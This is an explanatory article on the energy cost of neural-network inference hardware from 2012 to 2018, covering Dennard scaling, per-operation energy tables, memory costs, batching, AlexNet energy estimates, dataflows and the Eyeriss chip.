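# Hardware for neural-network inference, 2012 to 2018: energy per operation, specialised chips and the growth of compute

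## What it takes to run a neural network, and why chips had to change

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the process of computing those numbers from data, and inference is the use of the trained network on something new, such as a photograph or a spoken sentence. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding. Between 2012 and 2018 the amount of this arithmetic grew very fast, while general-purpose chips improved more slowly than they had for decades. Chip designers responded by building processors for neural networks that use much less energy per operation.

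### What a layer computes

A network processes its input in layers. The input is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of every pixel in a picture. Each layer turns one list into another, and the last list might hold a score for every kind of object the picture could show. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, give the formula for a single output of a layer:

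y_j = f( Σ_i W_ij × x_i + b )

The x_i are the layer's inputs, W_ij is the weight that connects input i to output j, and b is a learned constant. f is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without f, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

The weights of a layer form a table, or matrix, so computing all the outputs means multiplying a list of inputs by a matrix. To do this, the hardware repeats a step called the multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies one input by one weight and adds the result to a running sum. Each MAC counts as two operations. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and takes a million MACs, but it applies f only 1,000 times, so designers of neural-network chips concentrate on the MAC.

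In that example every input feeds every output, which makes the layer fully connected. Image networks rely more on convolutional layers, in which each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the input and the layer reuses the same few weights across the whole picture. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It has 61 million weights and needs 724 million MACs per image, so each weight is used in about twelve MACs on average. In a fully connected layer, each weight is used in just one. The difference affects energy use because a chip spends energy fetching a weight as well as multiplying by it.

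### Training and inference

Training usually starts from random weights. The program runs examples with known answers through the network and measures the gap between its output and the right answer, which is the loss L. It then adjusts every weight w a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new w = w − α × ∂L/∂w

Here α is a small number that sets the size of the step. A procedure called backpropagation finds all the derivatives by passing values backwards through the layers. Its arithmetic is similar to that of inference, but it has to keep every layer's intermediate results and generally needs more precise numbers. In 2017, according to Sze and colleagues, training a network still often took several hours to several days. Inference is a single forward pass with the weights fixed.

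One inference costs very little compared with a training run, but a company trains a model once or a few times and may then run it millions of times. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) argues that inference therefore costs more than training for systems in regular use, and repeats an estimate that it makes up as much as 90% of the total cost. That estimate is a rough industry figure from an Amazon Web Services talk on cutting the cost of inference, but the argument about repeated use doesn't depend on it.

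Inference also tends to have a deadline. A training run can take an extra minute without much harm, but a person is waiting for a search result, and a drone has to steer immediately. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the developers of one Google application required 99% of answers to arrive within 7 milliseconds. Some inference has no such limit, such as processing stored images overnight. Google's engineers had expected more of their users to accept slower answers.

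### Weights, memory and batches

A chip reads numbers from two main kinds of memory. SRAM is on the chip and is fast, but it takes up a lot of room, so a processor has only megabytes of it. DRAM is usually on separate chips and holds gigabytes, but reading it takes longer and uses far more energy.

Most networks of the period were too big to fit in a chip's SRAM. At 32 bits (4 bytes) per weight, AlexNet's 61 million weights fill 244 megabytes. The Intel server processor in Google's comparison had about 51 megabytes of on-chip memory, and the Nvidia graphics processor had 8. The weights therefore stayed in DRAM, and the chip had to fetch them repeatedly.

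Batching reduces how often a chip must fetch weights, because the chip processes a group of inputs together and uses each fetched weight for all of them. With a batch of 64, a fully connected layer does 64 MACs per weight read, instead of one. Batching also adds delay, since early arrivals wait for the rest of the group and the larger job takes longer to finish. Jouppi and colleagues measured this on the Intel processor. With batches of 64, it completed 13,194 inferences per second, but the slowest 1% of requests took more than 21.3 milliseconds. Batches of 16 reduced that time to 7.2 milliseconds, close to the developers' response-time limit, but cut throughput by more than half, to 5,482 inferences per second.

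### Operations, watts and joules

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of numbers stored with a movable decimal point. FLOPs measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. Many papers write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, and some use the two interchangeably, so readers often have to work out from context which quantity an author means.

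Energy has the same pair of units. A joule is an amount of energy, and a watt is a rate, one joule per second. Dividing a chip's speed by its power makes the seconds cancel:

(operations / second) ÷ (joules / second) = operations / joule

So operations per second per watt, the figure on which chip makers compete, is the same thing as operations per joule. Its inverse is the energy per operation, which engineers usually give in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). Desislavov and colleagues use the relation to estimate what a single answer costs:

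energy per inference = operations per inference ÷ operations per joule

AlexNet needs about 1.42 billion FLOPs per image. Nvidia's K80, a graphics card that many researchers used in 2015, has two processors. In Google's servers, each processor had a peak speed of 2.8 trillion FLOP/s and a power rating of 150 watts. That works out to 18.7 billion operations per joule, or about 54 pJ per operation, so each image takes 1.42 ÷ 18.7 ≈ 0.076 joules. A camera that classified 30 frames a second at that energy per image would draw 2.3 watts, while the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) puts the power budget of an entire active phone at under a few watts.

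The calculation assumes that the chip runs at its peak speed, which real workloads seldom reach. Utilisation is the speed a chip achieves divided by its peak speed. At a utilisation of one quarter and the same power, each image would take four times as much energy, about 0.3 joules.

Desislavov and colleagues warn that computer-vision papers commonly count a multiply-accumulate as one operation, while chip makers count it as two. AlexNet therefore appears in the literature with both 724 million and 1.42 billion operations. Dividing the smaller number, from a vision paper, by the efficiency on a chip's data sheet gives about half the true energy.

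### Why power became the limit

For about four decades, chips improved through two separate trends. One was Moore's law, which concerns the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, predicted that the number fitting in a given area would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. The prediction does not cover how much power the transistors draw.

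Power was the subject of a 1974 paper by Robert Dennard and colleagues. Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and every voltage in it, by a factor κ, typically 1.4 from one generation of chips to the next. The National Research Council works through what follows. About twice as many transistors (κ²) fit in the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as fast (κ). The energy of a switch is proportional to the capacitance, roughly the amount of charge the circuit has to move per volt, multiplied by the square of the voltage. Capacitance and voltage each fall by κ, so the energy falls by κ³. For a chip of the same size:

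change in power = κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1

The new chip does almost three times as much switching per second on the same power. This is Dennard scaling, in which power per unit of area stays constant as transistors shrink.

It depended on lowering the voltage every time, and that stopped working because transistors leak. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, and even when it is off a little current gets through. The threshold has to come down along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow, and each cut of 100 millivolts raises the leakage about tenfold. Thresholds started out near 800 millivolts, so for many years the leakage was too small to matter. By the generation of chips with 90-nanometre features it had become a noticeable part of total power, and designers all but stopped lowering the voltages. With the voltage fixed, the energy of a switch falls only by κ:

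change in power = κ² × κ × 1/κ = κ² ≈ 2

A chip of the same size, run at full speed, would now draw twice the power of its predecessor. Air cooling could not handle the increase, because it can remove only about 130 watts from a processor.

Sources differ on when Dennard scaling ended. Jouppi (2024), in the talk *ML*, puts the end around 2004. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* gives the same year for the microprocessor industry's move to putting several processor cores on a chip instead of making one core faster. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, write that the scaling slowed markedly in 2007 and had almost ended by 2012. The earlier date matches the point at which voltages stopped falling in step with dimensions, and the later ones match the subsequent rise in measured power per area. Moore's law was weakening too. By Hennessy and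 Patterson's count, chips in 2018 held about one fifteenth of the transistors that the 1975 version of the law predicted. But transistor numbers kept growing well after the energy savings had faltered.

From then on, a designer with a fixed power budget could get more operations per second only by spending less energy on each, because power equals energy per operation multiplied by operations per second. The Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz drew that conclusion in a keynote address to the chip industry, *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014). He argued that power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on performance, and that further progress would require specialised computing engines.

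Multiple cores helped for a while, because a simpler, slower core uses less energy per instruction. The National Research Council expected this approach to yield a factor of ten at most. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* modelled the ten years from 2008, with chip size and power held constant and software that could use many cores. The modelled speed-up was 7.9 times on optimistic assumptions about transistors and 3.7 times on conservative ones, compared with 32 times if performance had doubled with each of the decade's five chip generations. General-purpose processors' performance on standard benchmarks grew about 52% a year in their best period, but Hennessy and Patterson put the rate at the end of their record at 3%.

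### Four kinds of chip

A central processing unit (CPU) can run any program, but spends much of its circuitry and energy on fetching, predicting and scheduling instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has a large number of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Nvidia and others developed GPUs to draw images, but they also suit matrix multiplication well. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. Microsoft has used FPGAs for neural networks in its data centres. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit, has circuits fixed at the factory for a narrow job. An accelerator is any chip, or part of a chip, that handles a narrow class of computations in place of the CPU.

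In a comparison that the National Research Council reproduced, specialised chips (ASICs) were roughly 1,000 times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors made with similar manufacturing technology. The chips were already old in 2011, and each ASIC was doing exactly the job it was designed for, so the figure is better read as a sign of what is possible than as a forecast for neural networks. But a typical ASIC cost $20 million to $50 million to design. Few products sold enough units to recover that cost, and in 2011 the industry was moving away from custom chips.

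### Why 2012

LeNet, a neural network dating from 1989, recognised handwritten digits, and banks used it in cash machines to read cheques. Its best-known version has 60,000 weights and needs 341,000 MACs per image, which is too little computation to justify designing a specialised chip.

AlexNet has about 1,000 times as many weights and needs about 2,000 times as many MACs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* and used GPUs to train it in a reasonable time. In 2012 they entered it in the ImageNet Challenge, a yearly contest in which programs learn from 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sort new ones into 1,000 categories. The best earlier entries had error rates of 25% or more, and AlexNet cut the rate by roughly ten percentage points. Its training run became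 the usual starting point for estimates of how fast training compute has grown.

Other competitors quickly switched to GPUs. Sze and colleagues counted four entrants using them in 2012 and 110 in 2014. The networks also grew. VGG-16, from 2014, takes 15.5 billion MACs to classify one image, 21 times as many as AlexNet.

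## The energy cost of arithmetic and of memory

Horowitz supported his case for specialised chips with a short table of rough estimates of the energy a processor uses for basic operations. The figures are for a 45-nanometre (45 nm) manufacturing process, which entered volume production around 2008. Google engineers later published corresponding figures for a 7 nm process, which dates from around 2018, in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021). All energies below are in picojoules.

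| Operation | 45 nm | 7 nm | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer add | 0.03 | 0.007 | 4.3× |
| 32-bit integer add | 0.1 | 0.03 | 3.3× |
| 16-bit floating-point add | 0.4 | 0.16 | 2.5× |
| 32-bit floating-point add | 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.4× |
| 8-bit integer multiply | 0.2 | 0.07 | 2.9× |
| 32-bit integer multiply | 3.1 | 1.48 | 2.1× |
| 16-bit floating-point multiply | 1.1 | 0.34 | 3.2× |
| 32-bit floating-point multiply | 3.7 | 1.31 | 2.8× |
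| 64-bit read, 8 KB SRAM | 10 | 7.5 | 1.3× |
| 64-bit read, 32 KB SRAM | 20 | 8.5 | 2.4× |
| 64-bit read, 1 MB SRAM | 100 | 14 | 7.1× |
| 64-bit read, ordinary DRAM | 1,300–2,600 | 1,300 | none |
| 64-bit read, stacked DRAM (HBM) | – | 250–450 | – |

The memory rows are easy to misread because many copies of the table omit how many bits each read delivers. *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016) reproduces Horowitz's figures with the cache column labelled 64-bit, so one read supplies two 32-bit weights or eight 8-bit ones. Two other papers, both co-authored by Horowitz, give DRAM figures consistent with 64-bit reads. *EIE* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives 640 pJ for 32 bits, half of Horowitz's lower figure. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (Pedram, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) gives 2,560 pJ for 64 bits, close to his upper one. Reading from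 DRAM of that generation therefore took between 20 and 40 pJ per bit.

The copies differ on SRAM. Han and colleagues list 5 pJ for a 32-bit read from a 32 KB memory, while a slide by Sze gives the same figure for 8 KB. Horowitz gives 10 pJ for a 64-bit read from 8 KB, and half of that is 5 pJ, so the 8 KB label fits. But halving is only a rough guide. Pedram and colleagues found that going from 16-bit to 64-bit reads raises an SRAM's energy per read by a factor of just 1.5, so narrow reads use more energy per bit.

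### Why wide multipliers cost so much

A binary multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. It multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, then adds up the partial results. Two n-bit numbers produce n² one-bit products, which is 64 for 8-bit numbers and 1,024 for 32-bit numbers. A multiplication four times as wide should therefore use about 16 times the energy, and in Horowitz's table it uses 15.5 times as much (3.1 pJ against 0.2 pJ). An adder works through only n columns, so its energy grows roughly in line with the width. The 32-bit integer add uses 3.3 times as much energy as the 8-bit one.

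Floating-point numbers consist of a string of significant digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10²³. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant bits, so its multiplier needs only 576 one-bit products, fewer than a 32-bit integer multiplier. It still uses a little more energy than the integer multiplier, because it also has to add the exponents, round the result and shift it back into standard form. A 32-bit floating-point add uses nine times as much energy as an integer add of the same width, because the circuit must first shift one of the numbers until the exponents match and may have to shift the answer afterwards.

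For a neural network, the useful figure is the energy of a whole multiply-accumulate. At 45 nm, a 32-bit floating-point multiply-accumulate takes 3.7 pJ for the multiplication and 0.9 pJ for the addition, or 4.6 pJ in total. An 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2 pJ, but the running sum needs more than 8 bits, because the product of two 8-bit numbers already fills 16 and a layer may add up thousands of these products. With a 32-bit integer addition at 0.1 pJ, the total is 0.3 pJ, about one fifteenth of the floating-point figure.

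### Why distant memory costs more

A memory is a grid of cells. To read a cell, the chip must send an address across the grid and bring the data back, and charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its length. If the grid is square, its sides grow as the square root of the number of cells, so Pedram and colleagues treat read energy as growing, to first order, as the square root of the memory's size. Horowitz's 45 nm figures follow this rule closely. From 8 KB to 32 KB, capacity quadruples and energy doubles. From 8 KB to 1 MB, capacity grows 128-fold and energy grows tenfold, compared with the 11-fold rise the rule predicts.

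Not every model has that shape. The University of Cambridge's *45nm SRAM Memory Area and Power Consumption* fits a straight line to simulated memories with a single bank of cells:

read energy in pJ = 5 + 0.000015 × number of bits

The line gives about 6 pJ for 8 KB, 9 pJ for 32 KB and 131 pJ for 1 MB. These values differ from Horowitz's by up to a factor of about two, which is a fair guide to the precision of any entry in the table.

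DRAM uses additional energy because data has to move between chips and because its internal organisation makes small reads wasteful. In an example from Stanford's *Hardware Specialization* (2024), a lecture for a course on parallel computing, a DRAM chip reads one byte by copying an entire row of about 2,000 bits into a buffer, then selecting the eight bits it needs and sending them over its pins. Reading the neighbouring bytes next takes much less energy, because the row is already in the buffer. The energy per bit therefore depends on how often successive requests fall in the same row.

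Almost none of the energy used to read a bit from DRAM goes into storing it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy held in a DRAM cell at about 0.01 pJ and the energy a processor uses to read that bit at about 5 pJ, 500 times as much. Sending a bit across a processor takes 0.6 pJ, while a 16-bit floating-point operation takes about 0.15 pJ in total.

Moving data within a single chip also takes more energy as the distance grows. Sentieys, in *Hardware Accelerators for DNNs*, uses figures from Bill Dally of Nvidia for a 28 nm process. A 64-bit floating-point operation takes 20 pJ. Moving 256 bits takes 26 pJ over the shortest distance in the comparison and 1,000 pJ over the longest. Moving one 64-bit number the longest distance therefore takes about 250 pJ, more than twelve times the energy of the floating-point operation.

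### The cost of handling instructions

Horowitz's arithmetic figures cover only the energy used by the circuit that adds or multiplies. In a conventional processor, arithmetic is a small part of the work of executing an instruction. The processor first reads the instruction from a cache and decodes it. It then checks whether the instruction must wait for an earlier one, finds a free arithmetic unit, and fetches the operands from the registers, the small set of storage slots nearest the arithmetic units. After the calculation, it writes the result back.

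In a simple embedded processor, supplying one instruction took 119 pJ, of which 107 pJ was used to read an 8 KB instruction cache. The arithmetic operation itself took 10 pJ. The processor also fetched 1.7 instructions for each useful one, because programs need extra instructions for loops and addresses. Supplying instructions therefore took about 200 pJ per useful operation, and the arithmetic used less than 5% of the combined energy, excluding the energy used to fetch data.

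GPUs spread this overhead better, but it still accounts for most of the energy of a plain multiply-add. In NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a 16-bit multiply-add uses 1.5 pJ, plus an overhead of 2,000%, or about 30 pJ. In the Stanford lecture, the overhead falls to 500% for an instruction that multiplies and sums four pairs of numbers, and to 27% for one that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices. These percentages are consistent with a nearly fixed overhead of 30 pJ per instruction, which is spread over one multiply-add in the first case and 64 in the last.

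Nvidia's K80 also appears to use most of its energy on things other than arithmetic. At peak speed it uses 54 pJ per operation, or 108 pJ per multiply-accumulate. By Horowitz's figures, the arithmetic in a 32-bit multiply-accumulate takes 4.6 pJ, about 4% of that total. It should take even less on the K80, which was made with a newer process. Jouppi says the first insight behind Google's Tensor Processing Unit concerns the energy used by control logic, SRAM and registers. Such chips save energy partly by having one instruction start a very large number of operations.

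### One image through AlexNet

AlexNet, with its 61 million weights and 724 million multiply-accumulates per image, shows how these costs combine. At 45 nm, the arithmetic in 32-bit floating point takes

724 million × 4.6 pJ ≈ 3.3 millijoules (mJ)

and in 8-bit integers

724 million × 0.3 pJ ≈ 0.22 mJ.

The weights have to come from DRAM at least once. At 32 bits each, two fit in a 64-bit read, so the chip makes 30.5 million reads:

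30.5 million × 1,300 pJ ≈ 40 mJ

If the weights are 8 bits each, one read fetches eight of them, and the 7.6 million reads take 9.9 mJ. When a batch of 100 images shares the reads, each image accounts for a hundredth of these amounts.

| Energy per image at 45 nm | 32-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3.3 mJ | 0.22 mJ |
| Weights from DRAM, single image | 40 mJ | 9.9 mJ |
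| Weights from DRAM, batch of 100 | 0.40 mJ | 0.10 mJ |
| Larger term, single image | DRAM, 12 times | DRAM, 46 times |
| Larger term, batch of 100 | Arithmetic, 8 times | Arithmetic, 2 times |

DRAM reads use most of the energy for a single image at either precision, but arithmetic uses most of it for a batch of 100. The two use equal energy at a batch size of about 12 in floating point and 46 in 8-bit integers. The batch size is larger for integers because the narrower numbers cut the energy of arithmetic fifteenfold but the energy of reading weights only fourfold. If a designer improves only the arithmetic, the chip soon spends nearly all its energy on memory.

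These results use the lower of Horowitz's two DRAM figures. Using the upper one would double every DRAM entry and make the two terms about equal in the 8-bit batch of 100, at 0.20 and 0.22 mJ, but it would not change the other conclusions.

*Hardware for Machine Learning* (2016) lists 666 million multiply-accumulates and 2.3 million weights for AlexNet's convolutional layers, and 58.6 million of each for its fully connected layers. In 32-bit floating point, the convolutional layers therefore need about 3.1 mJ for arithmetic and 1.5 mJ for reading weights, so arithmetic uses more energy even without batching. The fully connected layers need 0.27 mJ for arithmetic and 38 mJ for reading weights. They perform 8% of the network's multiply-accumulates but account for 96% of the energy used to read weights.

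Batching doesn't help a device that has to respond to each input immediately. Han and colleagues give the example of a car detecting pedestrians. They also calculate that a larger network, with a billion weights and running 20 inferences a second at 640 pJ per weight, would draw 12.8 watts for DRAM reads alone, several times the power budget of a phone. Their solution was to compress networks until the weights fit in on-chip SRAM.

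The AlexNet calculation counts weights and arithmetic but leaves out the energy of storing and fetching activations (also called feature maps), the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. *Designing Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks using Energy-Aware Pruning* (2016) estimated the energy of whole networks with this traffic included, and concluded that neither the number of weights nor the number of multiply-accumulates is a reliable guide to the total. By its estimate, GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 7 million weights and 1.43 billion multiply-accumulates, uses twice as much energy as AlexNet. The simple method above gives GoogLeNet 11 mJ for a single image, a quarter of AlexNet's 43 mJ. Over a batch of 100, it gives GoogLeNet 6.6 mJ per image and AlexNet 3.7 mJ, a ratio of 1.8. The ranking of two networks can therefore depend on how often the chip rereads the weights.

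### Memory access as a floor

With a large enough batch, DRAM reads use little energy per image, but the chip must still fetch operands for each multiply-accumulate. Suppose a chip keeps the current weights in an 8 KB SRAM and reads them again for every operation. A 10 pJ read delivers eight 8-bit weights, so each weight takes 1.25 pJ to read, about four times the 0.3 pJ used by the multiply-accumulate itself. Over AlexNet's 724 million operations, reading the weights takes 0.9 mJ, compared with 0.22 mJ for the arithmetic. The inputs and running sums require additional energy.

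Pedram and colleagues turned this into a general argument about specialised chips. Its core fits in one line:

energy per operation ≥ energy of the arithmetic + (energy per memory access ÷ operations per access)

A better arithmetic circuit reduces only the energy used for arithmetic. If memory takes half of a system's energy, even arithmetic that used no energy would at most double the system's efficiency. Pedram and colleagues put memory's share well above half when they include DRAM, so replacing only the processor should improve efficiency by less than a factor of two.

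Running more arithmetic units in parallel doesn't reduce the energy per memory access. A thousand units that each fetch their own operands use a thousand times as much energy on memory access as one unit does. Under a fixed power limit, the energy per access therefore limits how many operands a chip can fetch per second, however many arithmetic units it has.

Memory access reduces efficiency most for low-energy operations, which are the kind neural networks use. According to Pedram and colleagues, a 16-bit multiplication takes 0.62 pJ, while fetching a 16-bit number from an SRAM of 4,096 words takes 8 pJ. One such fetch per operation cuts the operations per joule by a factor of ten or more. A 64-bit floating-point multiplication takes 20 pJ, so a fetch from an SRAM with the same number of words cuts the operations per joule only to about a third. An operation normally reads two operands and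 writes one result. Even with a 16-word register file, these three accesses take 0.36 pJ, twice the energy of a 16-bit add.

If a DRAM access uses 100 times as much energy as a local one, sending 1% of accesses to DRAM roughly doubles the memory energy. Pedram and colleagues conclude that on-chip memory has to satisfy more than 99% of requests, and that an efficient system leaves its DRAM idle almost all the time, a state they call "dark memory". The only way to reach it is to perform more operations per DRAM access, which depends on the algorithm as much as on the chip. Some programs reuse so little data that no accelerator could help them much, but matrix multiplication can reuse a great deal.

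*Energy awareness in low precision neural networks* (2022) argues, against the usual emphasis on memory, that computation often uses more energy than memory movement in modern accelerators. In its comparison, computation uses 48 to 9,677 times as much. Part of the reason is better hardware. Some accelerators hold very large amounts of memory next to their arithmetic units, and the paper cites a DRAM design that needs only 1.95 pJ per bit, a tenth of Horowitz's lower figure. But the comparison also relies on estimates for complete GPU instructions. These probably include much of the energy used for fetching and decoding, which Horowitz's arithmetic figures exclude. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count as computation. The floor still applies to any chip that has removed the instruction overhead.

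### From 45 nm to 7 nm

From 45 nm to 7 nm, the energy used by arithmetic operations fell by factors of 2.1 to 4.3, while the energy used to read the two smaller SRAMs fell by factors of only 1.3 and 2.4. As a result, reading 64 bits from an 8 KB SRAM took 50 times as much energy as an 8-bit multiplication at 45 nm, and 107 times as much at 7 nm.

Wires explain much of the difference. McLellan (2021), in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs*, summarises the Google paper: the energy per unit length of wire fell by less than half, and SRAM in the 7 nm process was about a fifth as dense as ideal scaling from 65 nm would have made it. The lower density makes the wires across a memory longer. The 1 MB SRAM is an exception, as its energy per read fell from 100 to 14 pJ. Google's engineers excluded it from their stated range for SRAM and, judging by the arithmetic, from their average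 gain of 2.6. If the figure is representative, large on-chip memories became much more energy-efficient relative to small ones, since at 7 nm reading from a 1 MB SRAM takes less than twice as much energy as reading from an 8 KB one.

The table shows no improvement in ordinary DRAM. The saving came from packaging. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of several DRAM chips with vertical connections running through them. The stack sits beside the processor on a shared slice of silicon, and 1,024 parallel wires link the two. The wires save energy because they are short, and their number allows a high total data rate. The Google paper's text gives a 6.3-fold improvement in DRAM energy from packaging, but the figures in its table, 250 to 450 pJ against 1,300 pJ, imply a factor of 2.9 to 5.2.

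Repeating the AlexNet calculation at 7 nm gives 1.2 mJ for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 0.07 mJ for 8-bit integer arithmetic. Reading the weights once from HBM takes 7.6 to 13.7 mJ at 32 bits and 1.9 to 3.4 mJ at 8 bits. For a single image, reading the weights thus takes 6 to 11 times as much energy as the arithmetic in floating point, and 26 to 47 times as much in 8-bit integers. At 45 nm the ratios were 12 and 46. With HBM, memory energy fell roughly in proportion to arithmetic energy, whereas with ordinary DRAM the ratios would have grown to about 32 and 137.

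The Google engineers described logic as relatively "free" in comparison with wires and SRAM. Extra arithmetic is therefore worth doing wherever it avoids a memory access. One suggestion in the Stanford lecture is that a program may save energy by recomputing a value instead of storing it and reading it back. Wires also affected the layout of Google's chips. The first Tensor Processing Unit had one large core, and the next two generations had two smaller ones, because signals had become slow to cross a large core. Jouppi's rougher estimate is that the energy used by computation has fallen to about a third since 2014, while the energy used by SRAM access has hardly changed, so reusing data after fetching it matters more than before.

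### Energy outside the table

Horowitz's figures give the energy of a single operation, such as one addition or one memory read. A running chip also uses energy while doing no useful work.

Leakage is hard to include in a general table because it can vary more than tenfold between designs in the same process. The Cambridge notes give 82 nanowatts per bit for 45 nm SRAM. At that rate, a memory big enough to hold AlexNet's weights at 8 bits each would leak 40 watts continuously, while reading the same weights from DRAM 30 times a second would take only 0.3 watts. But designers can choose slower transistors that leak far less. In the compressed-network chip of Han and colleagues, also designed for 45 nm, each processing unit holds 131,000 weights at 8 bits per entry. At the Cambridge rate, each unit's weight memory would leak 86 milliwatts, but all the memory in a unit draws only 5.4 milliwatts,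 including reads.

Han and colleagues also show how power is divided in a specialised chip that never reads a weight from DRAM and has no conventional instructions to fetch. Memory still takes 59% of the power. The clock network, which keeps the circuits in step, takes 20%, and the arithmetic unit takes 13%.

Losses outside the chip can be even larger. Borkar (2013) estimated that a computer system performing a trillion floating-point operations per second used about 3,000 watts, of which computation took 100 and memory 150. About 2,500 watts went to instruction decoding and control, address translation, power-supply losses and inefficient features of the design. Data centres use more power for cooling.

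In a device that is mostly idle, standby power can use far more energy than inference. Take a doorbell camera that runs AlexNet once a minute in 8-bit integers. By the figures above, the arithmetic and the DRAM reads take about 10 mJ. If the hardware draws 10 mW while it waits, it uses 600 mJ in the same minute, and halving the energy of each inference would save less than 1% of the total. Jokic, Azarkhish and colleagues (2021), in *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs*, warn that efficiency figures for low-power chips become misleading in this range because idle power no longer shrinks with the workload. They add that published designs often leave out the energy of communicating with sensors and external memory. Communication was the largest use of power in two of the four mobile systems they examined, both smartphones.

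## How specialised chips reduce energy: data reuse, narrow numbers and skipped work

A chip can use less energy on a neural network by fetching each number from memory less often, by storing and computing with narrower numbers, or by skipping multiplications whose result is zero. Between 2014 and 2017, research groups designed chips around each technique and reported energy savings of tenfold to 24,000-fold over existing processors. The larger figures depend heavily on which processor and networks the designers chose for comparison.

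### Which numbers recur in a convolution

In a convolutional layer, a filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the input. The input usually consists of several stacked grids of numbers, called channels, such as the red, green and blue parts of a picture. A filter has a separate grid of weights for each input channel, and it produces one output channel. Lecture notes from the University of Utah set out the computation as seven nested loops, shown here with the multiply-accumulate at their centre:

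```
for each image n in the batch
  for each output channel m
    for each input channel c
      for each output column x
        for each output row y
          for each filter column i
            for each filter row j
              out[n,m,x,y] += W[m,c,i,j] × in[n,c,x+i,y+j]
```

The weight W[m,c,i,j] does not depend on n, x or y, so the same weight is used at every position in every image. The input does not depend on m, so every filter uses it. AlexNet's third convolutional layer has 384 filters, each with 3 × 3 weights for each of 256 input channels, and each output channel has 13 × 13 values. Each weight is therefore used in 169 multiply-accumulates per image. Each input value is used in up to 3,456, because each of the 384 filters multiplies it by up to nine weights. Each output is the sum of 2,304 products, and the chip has to keep a running total, or partial sum, until it has added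 the last one.

A multiply-accumulate needs three reads (weight, input and partial sum) and one write. Sze and colleagues calculate that if all of these went to DRAM, AlexNet would need nearly 3 billion DRAM accesses per image. Perfect data reuse would reduce that to 61 million, about one for each weight.

A designer can reorder a layer's loops without changing the answer. A designer can also split a loop into blocks, which is called tiling, so that the data for one block fits in on-chip memory. *Diannao Family*, an overview of four accelerators, reports that tiling cut the memory traffic of a fully connected layer by about half. Most of the remaining traffic came from the weights, which such a layer uses only once per input.

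### Dataflows

Most of these accelerators contain an array of processing elements, each with a multiplier, an adder and sometimes a small memory. The elements share a larger on-chip buffer, which exchanges data with DRAM. A dataflow is a plan for which numbers stay inside the elements and which move.

In a weight-stationary dataflow, each processing element loads a weight and keeps it while the inputs stream past. The chip rarely rereads a weight, but partial sums have to move between elements. The neuFlow accelerator worked this way. Each of its eight engines had 100 multipliers, enough to hold a 10 × 10 filter.

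An output-stationary dataflow gives each processing element one output to compute. The partial sum stays in the element until it is complete, while weights and inputs arrive from outside. Neighbouring outputs depend on overlapping parts of the input, so elements can pass input values to each other instead of reading them from the buffer again.

Sze's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed the row-stationary dataflow, which gives each element one row of a filter and one row of the input. Suppose the filter row has three weights and the input row has five values. The element multiplies the weights by inputs 1 to 3 and adds up the products, then does the same with inputs 2 to 4 and 3 to 5. For each new step, it drops one input and fetches another. In total, 11 numbers enter or leave the element (three weights, five inputs and three results) for nine multiply-accumulates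 (MIT slides, 2017). Without reuse, the nine operations would need 36 accesses.

A filter with three rows occupies a column of three elements, which add their results vertically to produce one row of output. The next column applies the same filter rows to input rows one step further down and produces the next row of output. Elements in the same horizontal line therefore share a filter row, and elements along the same diagonal share an input row.

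Sze and colleagues compared the dataflows in a simulation with 256 processing elements, equal chip area and AlexNet's convolutional layers in batches of 16. The weight-stationary design used the least energy on weights, and the output-stationary designs used the least on partial sums. The row-stationary design used the least in total, and the alternatives used 1.4 to 2.5 times as much. Sze and colleagues also invented the row-stationary design, so the comparison is not independent. Even if their figures are accurate, the choice of dataflow matters much less than having local memory, since they find that reuse can cut DRAM reads in these layers by a factor of up to 500.

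### Eyeriss, measured in silicon

MIT's Eyeriss chip (2016) uses the row-stationary dataflow and 16-bit numbers, and has 168 processing elements and a 108 KB shared buffer. Its 65 nm manufacturing process was about four generations behind the 14 to 16 nm processes of the leading chips of 2016. On AlexNet's convolutional layers, the finished chip processed 34.7 images per second at 278 milliwatts (Chen, 2017, *Eyeriss*), which works out to 8.0 mJ per image and 12 pJ per multiply-accumulate. It reached 69% of its peak speed because some processing elements had no work and the whole array had to wait while data moved to and from DRAM.

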